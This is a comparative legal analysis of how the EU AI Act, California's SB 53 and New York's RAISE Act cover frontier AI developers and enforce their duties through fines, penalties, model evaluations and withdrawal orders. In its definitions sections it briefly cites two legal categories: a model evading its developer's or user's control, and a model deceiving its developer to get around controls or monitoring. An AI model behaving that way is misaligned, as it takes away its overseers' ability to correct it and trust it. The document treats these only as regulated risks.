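# How frontier AI duties are enforced and penalised in the EU, California and New York

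## Which companies and duties do the three laws cover?

Since August 2025, companies that build the most capable AI models have been legally required to examine how those models could cause large-scale harm and to report on it to the authorities or the public. The first of the three laws compared here was the European Union's AI Act, a broad statute on artificial intelligence with a separate chapter on these companies. California followed with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, and New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

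The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the EU law through a department called the AI Office. In California, the attorney general enforces the state's law. New York divides enforcement between its attorney general and an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives the DFS office's full name as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust.

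### Thresholds and definitions

The AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models", or GPAI models. The statutory definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers models that show significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

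Nobody can measure "significant generality" directly, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total roughly measures how much computing went into training. A model above the threshold may still be excluded if its abilities are narrow, and a versatile model below it may still count. The rule comes from non-binding guidelines, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

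The heavier duties apply to GPAI models with systemic risk. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training passes 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The provider (the company that places the model on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. At that point, the provider may argue that the model is less capable than the number of operations suggests. If the Commission disagrees, the heavier duties apply from the day the model reached the threshold.

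This threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and EU governments. The text as of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10^25.

California and New York set a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. In both states, a frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general output and many uses) trained using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The wording is the same in the enacted California text, available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form. A frontier developer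 is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

The revenue test matters because only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and only they face the civil penalties that the two attorneys general can seek. For example, California requires a transparency report and incident reports from a start-up with $100 million in sales that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but SB 53 itself provides no civil penalty if the start-up skips them. In the EU, the same start-up would have every systemic-risk duty, since Article 51 has no revenue test. If a rich company trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the EU would presume systemic risk, but neither state would treat the model as a frontier model.

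These definitions may change. SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to prefer tests that a company can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. Only the legislature can adopt the updates. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

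Where a company is based does little to limit which of the laws cover it. The AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that make a model available in the EU, whether by download, through a cloud service or inside another product. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. SB 53 contains no such limit, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that it may therefore apply outside California. A large developer that sells access to its best model over the internet is likely to be covered by all three.

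The laws mostly do not cover companies that use or adapt other developers' models. In the EU, on the Commission's reading, a business that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research, but California has no such exemption.

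### Shared duties

Four duties appear in some form in all three laws, though the EU version often has a different audience.

| Duty | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks; the EU's Code of Practice adds a written framework | Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework |
| Model documentation | A technical file for the AI Office on request, and another for companies that build on the model | A public transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model |
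| Incident reports | Serious incidents, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Critical safety incidents, to California's Office of Emergency Services or New York's DFS office |
| Truthful statements | Accurate answers to the AI Office's requests | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |

A frontier AI framework is a document explaining how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. California and New York both list ten matters it must address, including the capability thresholds the developer treats as dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from using the model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Neither state sets a limit on acceptable risk. The developer writes its own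 rules and breaks the law if it doesn't follow them, so a cautious company can expose itself to more liability than one whose framework is vague. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks regardless of what they have promised.

The EU also defines the relevant risks more broadly than the two states do. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Systemic risk in the EU includes serious effects on public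 health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Very large-scale discrimination, for example, could count as a systemic risk but would be hard to fit into either state's definition.

The state laws mainly require documentation for the public, while the EU mainly requires it for regulators. Under the state laws, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The model cards and system cards that companies already publish satisfy this duty if they contain the required information, and companies may redact trade secrets or security-sensitive details if they explain why. The EU's technical file, which is written for officials, is more detailed and covers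 architecture, training data, computing resources and energy use.

California and New York define a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require harm that has already happened: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth, which can be a near miss, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The two states set different reporting deadlines, and the EU's general rule is "without undue delay".

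California and New York forbid all frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large ones from misleading others about whether they follow their frameworks. Both states exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act have no matching rule on public statements, though Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that a provider who gives the AI Office inaccurate information may face a fine for that alone.

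### Duties that only one side has

The EU imposes more duties than either state. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which evaluators deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers in California and New York must describe their testing and security practices in their frameworks, but neither state's law sets a standard of adequacy for those practices. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists further duties for all GPAI providers that are unrelated to catastrophic risk: a policy for complying with EU copyright law, a public summary of the training content, and information for companies that build on the model. Providers from outside the EU must also have an authorised representative there. Open-source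 models are exempt from some of these duties unless they carry systemic risk.

The state laws also impose a few duties of their own. Large frontier developers must send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This gives officials some information about models that the public cannot yet use. California protects employees who report dangers. New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement that includes details of their ownership before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

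### The Code of Practice

The AI Act states its duties in general terms, such as "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", and the Code of Practice explains what would be enough to meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every GPAI provider, while its safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. That chapter contains the EU counterpart of the frontier AI framework, a "Safety and Security Framework", in which a provider must, among other things, set out who in the company is responsible for each part of risk management (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

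Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported, and is not on the list. A company that refuses must still comply with the AI Act and show by other adequate means that it does, and the Commission judges whether those means suffice. The Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code.

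### Dates

The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office collected information from providers and discussed their practices with them, and it treated signatories who had not yet carried out the whole Code as acting in good faith. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 package that postponed other parts of the AI Act, did not change these dates, according to Wilson Sonsini.

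California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

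The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed prohibited the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and identified large developers by their spending on computing. The amended text drops the prohibition and uses California's revenue test instead of the spending test, so descriptions of the Act from before March 2026 are unreliable. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

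### Administrative fines and civil penalties

The Commission can impose administrative fines on providers that break the AI Act. It investigates, decides for itself whether a provider has broken the law, and sets the amount. A provider that objects must take the Commission to the EU's courts. The AI Office now has several powers, including fines, demands for information and orders to reduce risk.

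Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty, and only by suing. The attorney general must persuade the court that the developer violated the law and that the violation was serious enough to justify the amount sought. The RAISE Act gives New York's attorney general the same route. Where an EU investigation would end with a decision in Brussels, either state would still have to sue and might lose.

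In one exception, New York's DFS office can levy a penalty itself, after notice and a hearing, if a large frontier developer fails to file its disclosure statement, files false information in it or does not pay its share of the office's costs. The statute calls this a civil penalty too, although it works like an administrative fine.

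## What can the EU AI Office demand, order and fine?

Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act set out how the Commission supervises providers of GPAI models, and Article 101 covers fines.

### Who decides

As amended, Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the GPAI duties and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Early versions of the Act gave the two bodies distinct roles, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), but the AI Office became part of the Commission. The Act's definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*, treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. In practice, AI Office staff question providers, test models and prepare cases, while the Commission takes the formal decisions.

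National regulators, which supervise many of the products built with AI, cannot fine a provider for breaking the GPAI duties. They can only ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own work. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees an advantage in this because the EU left enforcement of its data protection law to national authorities in 27 countries, and some of them have drawn criticism for limited resources and inconsistent decisions.

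The AI Office can look into a provider on its own initiative, and it monitors whether signatories keep to the Code of Practice. It can also act on a complaint from a company that builds on the model, or on a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. A simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website explaining the Act. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

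### Requests for documents and information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documents a provider must already keep, such as the technical file on its model, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. It can also request information for the scientific panel, if the panel shows that its work requires it. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The article sets no minimum number of days for the deadline.

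A provider's lawyers may answer a request on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any mistakes. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to decide in advance who will handle a request, who will do the legal review of the answer and who will check its accuracy.

Before it sends a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Articles 92 and 93 also allow this. Its less formal talks with providers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, began in 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes those talks as "a first tool of choice", with the formal powers reserved for cases where they are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

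None of these articles lets officials search a provider's offices. The AI Omnibus created inspection powers in 2026, but for AI systems (finished products such as chatbots), not the models inside them. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the new rules cover systems a company builds on its own GPAI model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. On paper, then, a company could face an inspection over its chatbot but not over its compliance with the GPAI duties. For those duties, the AI Office depends on what the provider hands over and what officials can learn by testing the model.

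### Testing a model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk class to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states.

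The AI Office can test a model with systemic risk that seems dangerous without first requesting information, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It must request information first only when it is checking compliance. Christoph describes the Office's powers as escalating from requests to tests to orders, and most cases will probably follow that sequence.

The Act specifies only that the Commission may request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the procedural rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). These rules took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

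The procedural rules let the Commission demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and the most valuable thing many AI companies own), access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline.

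Some of the rules seem designed to stop a provider from complying in form only. The Commission can set minimum standards for speed and capacity so that a slow connection does not delay testing. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the provider could read the evaluators' questions and adjust the model or its explanations before the results came in.

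The Commission may hire independent experts to do the testing. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, choose from a list drawn up after an open call, or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure. When judging whether an expert is independent of AI companies, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, along with any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves the expert does not meet the criteria.

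Finding such people may be difficult. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and some of those who are will have gained their experience under contract to the developers. Under the rules, the Commission must take such contracts into account, but they do not automatically disqualify an evaluator.

### Orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model

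Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider. These requests are effectively orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that fails to carry them out.

Among other powers, Article 93 lets the Commission require providers to take appropriate steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover GPAI providers in general. The text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra safety duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can order providers of those models to reduce risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level.

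If a provider of a model with systemic risk is slow to report serious incidents, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, but Article 93 gives the Commission no express power to order faster reporting. Christoph and the Future of Life Institute both describe the Article 93 power as covering a provider's obligations in general, which is broader than the wording. A court might accept their reading, since it would be strange for the Commission to have weaker powers over the more dangerous models. Until a court does, a provider could contest such an order.

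The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This is the most drastic power in the Act's GPAI rules, but Article 93 subjects it only to the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The power would be easiest to use against a model that the provider runs on its own servers. A recall may achieve little if people have already downloaded the weights.

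During a structured dialogue, a provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission may then make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where the Commission can close a case without finding an infringement if the company under investigation offers to change its behaviour. This saves both sides time and gives the public a safer model sooner, but the Commission never decides whether the provider broke the law.

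In urgent cases, the procedural rules allow the Commission to impose interim measures before it opens proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act do not mention interim measures, so a provider subject to one might argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislators did not grant. Article 101 also sets no specific fine for ignoring an interim measure.

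### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is therefore the limit for any provider with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", so a breach that a careful company could not have avoided is not enough. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives four grounds:

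- The provider infringed the relevant provisions of the AI Act, for example by failing to assess systemic risks.
- It did not comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or its answer was incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
- It did not carry out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93.
- It did not give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

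A provider can be fined for obstructing an investigation even if the investigation would have cleared it. The maximum is the same whatever the ground for the fine. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

The least precise ground for a fine is infringing the "relevant provisions". These clearly include the main duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Future of Life Institute argues that they probably also include procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold, appointing a representative and cooperating with the authorities. That reading seems right, because otherwise a company could ignore the notification duty without risking a fine, but no court has ruled on it.

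The maximum fine of 7% of turnover that many descriptions of the AI Act mention comes from Article 99, which covers different breaches and mostly leaves the penalty rules to the member states.

| Breach | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) | Article |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI duties, including requests from the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 101 |
| Prohibited uses of AI | 7% of turnover or €35 million | 99 |
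| Most other duties concerning AI systems | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 99 |
| Misleading information to national authorities | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | 99 |

The 7% limit applies only to practices that Article 5 of the Act bans, such as certain forms of manipulation and social scoring. A frontier model developer could face it for using AI in one of those ways, but not for a poor risk assessment or a missing technical file. Christoph's 1% limit matches the last row of the table, which covers answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

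Article 99 also limits fines for small companies to the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. Article 101 has no equivalent, so a start-up with a GPAI model and €20 million in turnover could in theory face a fine of €15 million. The Commission would have trouble justifying one that large, since it must consider proportionality.

Article 101 has few rules for setting a fine below the limit. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Article 99 has a much longer list of factors for national regulators, including how far the company cooperated, how much it gained and what it did to help the people it harmed. The Commission could consider these factors as part of gravity or proportionality, but Article 101 does not require it to.

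It is also unclear whether the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions them in its list of factors for setting an amount, and the procedural rules on time limits mention them too. But the sentence that gives the Commission its power mentions only fines. By contrast, Rijo reports that the AI Omnibus explicitly allowed periodic payments for AI systems under the Commission's direct supervision. A provider that would rather pay a single fine than hand over its model weights might challenge periodic payments in court.

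### How the Code of Practice affects a fine

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify how much weight these commitments carry, or whether they raise or lower the fine. The natural reading is that a provider which signed the Code and made a serious effort to follow it should pay less than one which did neither. A provider that signed the Code and then ignored it could be worse off, because its signature would make it hard to claim it did not know what the Commission expected.

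Following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the Act. The Future of Life Institute points out that codes of practice create no "presumption of conformity", the rule under which a product that meets an official EU standard counts as lawful unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission could accept that a company had done everything in the Code and still find an infringement, though it would need to explain why.

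Signing probably affects whether a case starts more than it affects the size of a fine. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and, according to Christoph, warns other providers to expect more requests for information and to give more detailed answers. A company deciding whether to sign may value fewer requests more than an uncertain discount on a fine it may never receive.

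### The course of a case

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a provider released a model without properly assessing whether it could help people carry out cyberattacks. The Office would normally start with a technical compliance dialogue. If the answers were unsatisfactory, it could formally request the risk assessment and test results, and then test the model itself. The Commission can use all these powers before it opens proceedings, so a provider may be under investigation for a long time without facing a formal case.

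Opening proceedings signals that the Commission is considering a fine. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages plus annexes. That minimum is short for answering a technical case that officials may have spent a year preparing, but the Commission can set a longer deadline, or extend it if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons. It can disregard anything that arrives late. The procedural rules do not provide for an oral hearing.

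The provider can ask to see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. The Commission generally shows the full, unredacted file only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named. These advisers may not share what they read with anyone who has not signed the same terms, including the provider.

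This arrangement protects competitors and customers who supply evidence, but the provider's own engineers, who know the model best, may never see part of the case against their company. The outside advisers have one week to ask for a version of a document that they can show their client, and the Commission should agree only if the provider cannot defend itself properly without that version. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers. Neither the provider nor its advisers can see the internal papers of the Commission, the scientific panel or national authorities unless the Commission needs them to prove the infringement.

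The Commission then imposes a fine or closes the case. If a complaint from a company building on the model led to the proceedings, the Commission must hear that company before closing them. It can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks binding commitments, if the information behind the decision was incomplete or misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. This last ground could be important because a model's risks may change when people find new uses for it or connect it to new tools.

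If the provider appeals a fine to the Court of Justice, Article 101 gives the Court "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase it. An appeal therefore risks a larger fine. Other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, are also open to review, according to the passage of the Act's preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The Court can normally only uphold or annul those decisions.

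### Time limits for a fine

The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years start when it stops, so a provider that never writes a required document cannot escape a fine by waiting.

Any step the European Commission takes to investigate the conduct restarts the five-year limitation period. Its procedural rules list four such steps: a request for information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The period can restart more than once, but it ends after ten years at most, not counting time spent in court over the Commission's decision.

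For example, if an infringement ends in March 2027, the Commission has until March 2032 to impose a fine. If it sends a request for information in February 2030, the deadline moves to February 2035. A second request in 2034 would move it to 2039, but the ten-year limit makes March 2037 the final deadline. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

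An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year limitation period, so a provider cannot make the period expire by prolonging the dialogue. The list of steps that restart it does not mention the less formal technical compliance dialogues, but the rule covers "any action" taken for an investigation, and the Commission might argue that some of those dialogues qualify.

These rules for GPAI models, in force since August, are easy to confuse with a similar set that the Commission published in draft on 12 October 2026. The draft covers the AI systems that the AI Omnibus placed under the Commission's direct supervision and does not affect the GPAI duties. Rijo reports that it has the same five-year and ten-year limits and also allows only outside advisers to access the file, but that it lists six steps that restart the period. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission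 planned to adopt the final version before the end of the year, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

### Can one body advise providers and punish them?

The AI Office helps providers comply, worked with them and others on the Code, and investigates them if they fall short. These jobs may conflict. If officials spend a year discussing a company's risk assessments and then declare them unlawful, the company will ask why nobody objected sooner. If they find that a signatory followed the Code and still broke the law, they cast doubt on a document that the Commission judged adequate. In both situations, continuing the discussions is easier than finding a breach. Companies may also be less candid in these discussions if their answers could lead to a formal request.

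Christoph thinks that if the first dialogues produce firm commitments, they will show that the system can get results without years of litigation, but if they end in vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office does not want a confrontation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that, before the powers took effect, a group of researchers and civil society organisations urged the Commission in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

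The Commission sees dialogue as part of supervision and says the talks let it check compliance while helping providers improve. An official told Soares that the Commission intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" after August. There is a good case for this, because developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, and a company that expects to be fined for every admission will admit very little. The roles are also more separate than they first appear, since independent experts drafted the Code, and the AI Office has one team for regulation and compliance and another for AI safety.

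A period of cooperation does not always make the Commission reluctant to enforce. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they made platforms take the law more seriously. The comparison is limited because the Commission's platform team had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience from competition cases.

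The procedural safeguards mostly protect providers from an overly harsh regulator. A provider can see evidence, reply to the findings and appeal to the Court. If the AI Office is too lenient, there may be no decision for anyone to appeal. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this may make outsiders more important, given how much trust the Commission has promised signatories. The scientific panel can make the AI Office decide within two weeks whether to act, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, but neither can force the Commission to open a case.

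## What can California's attorney general penalise under SB 53?

California's rule on penalties is two sentences long. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that SB 53 requires
- makes a false or misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits
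- fails to report a safety incident as the law requires
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The section lists no factors for judging severity and sets no time limit for suing. The European Commission has a regulation on how to run a case, but a California judge would have to settle many of the same points from the section's two sentences and the state's general law.

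### Documents, incidents and promises

To avoid a penalty, a developer must publish documents that are "compliant" as well as on time. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies this to the framework, any material change to it, the transparency reports and the summaries of internal risks sent to the state. A framework that leaves out one of the ten required matters could therefore lead to a penalty, though presumably a smaller one than having no framework.

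However, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, notes that a developer only has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, so a framework that describes a weak approach to all ten matters would probably comply.

A few duties carry no penalty of their own. For example, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, and every large developer must review its framework annually. Breaking either rule is not a failure to publish or transmit a document, so the attorney general could probably penalise a skipped review only if the developer's framework promised one.

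A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. A late report counts as a violation, but a developer can amend its report as it learns more. Because the deadline runs from discovery, it may never start for a company that monitors its models badly. The attorney general might then rely on the company's framework, which must describe how it identifies incidents.

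Only the penalty for failing to follow its own framework covers how a company handles risk, beyond what it writes and reports. For example, a framework might promise that outside experts will test whether every new model could help someone make biological weapons. If the company skips the test to meet a launch date, it has violated SB 53 even if the model turns out to be harmless.

The Act is less clear about a company that changes its promise first. A developer has 30 days to publish a material change, and the Act does not expressly stop it from applying the change before publishing it. It could drop the outside test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework three weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the framework a developer must follow is the one it has published, because the same sentence of the Act imposes the duties to publish a framework and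 to follow it. I expect a court would be sympathetic to that argument, but the wording does not settle the question.

The attorney general cannot seek a penalty under section 22757.15 solely because a model caused harm. A developer whose frontier model contributed to a hundred deaths would owe nothing under that section if it had followed its framework, reported the incident on time and misled nobody. The vetoed SB 1047 would have penalised developers whose models caused death, injury or damage to property.

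### Honest mistakes

SB 53 exempts a false or misleading statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable. If careful tests lead a company to say that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, and the tests later prove wrong, the exemption should apply. An executive who sincerely says the same thing without reading test results that show the opposite acts in good faith but probably not reasonably.

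The ban could cover what a developer tells a customer, an investor or an official, because it is not limited to public statements. It applies only to statements that are "materially" false or misleading, which excludes trivial errors.

The good-faith exemption applies only to statements. A developer that misses a deadline through an honest oversight or misunderstands its own framework has still violated the Act. Unlike the EU's rule on fines, section 22757.15 does not require intent or negligence, although a court could treat an innocent mistake as less severe and set a low penalty.

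### Counting violations

The Act caps the penalty for each violation but does not define "violation", so the maximum total penalty depends on how violations are counted. A framework that omits three required matters could be one violation or three. If a company repeats a misleading claim in ten interviews, the attorney general might count ten violations, while the company would argue for one. The Act also has no daily penalty for as long as a required document is missing.

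Draft amendments in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of July 2025 referred to "a violation involving the missing or late publication or submission of a document". This suggests that the drafters counted each missing document as one violation, however many details it should have contained. The final law omits this wording, so a court need not follow it.

One event can lead to several violations. If a developer ignores its framework, hides the resulting incident from the state and then publicly denies that anything happened, it has broken three rules, and the maximum penalty would be at least $3 million. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), an article for the San Francisco Public Press, describes the cap as $1 million "per event", which is too low for a case like this.

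### Money but no orders

Section 22757.15 lets the attorney general seek a financial penalty from a developer that has published no framework, but it gives no power to make the developer publish one or to delay a model's release. It does not mention injunctions, the court orders that make a company do something or stop doing it. The European Commission, by contrast, can order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

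The omission of injunctions from the attorney general's powers looks deliberate. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek injunctions and damages, and SB 53 itself allows injunctions only for employees who suffer retaliation after reporting dangers. A court could infer that the legislature knew how to provide for injunctions and chose not to.

Other state laws may fill the gap, since SB 53 expressly leaves existing rights and remedies in place. The most obvious is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, for instance, alleges a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

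SB 53 also gives the attorney general no special power to demand documents, whereas SB 1047 would have let the office request unredacted copies of a developer's safety records. The office still has its ordinary investigative tools, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) shows that it uses them on AI companies. According to the announcement, the department is also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

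### What backs the duties of smaller developers?

The penalties in section 22757.15 do not apply to frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, even though these developers must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements.

In July 2025, SB 53 applied only to large developers, and any violation could lead to a penalty. Late amendments in September gave smaller companies some duties of their own, but penalties still applied only to large developers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, defended the lighter treatment at a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He said he did not want to place the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that smaller companies would still have "some level of obligation", but he did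 not explain how the state would enforce it.

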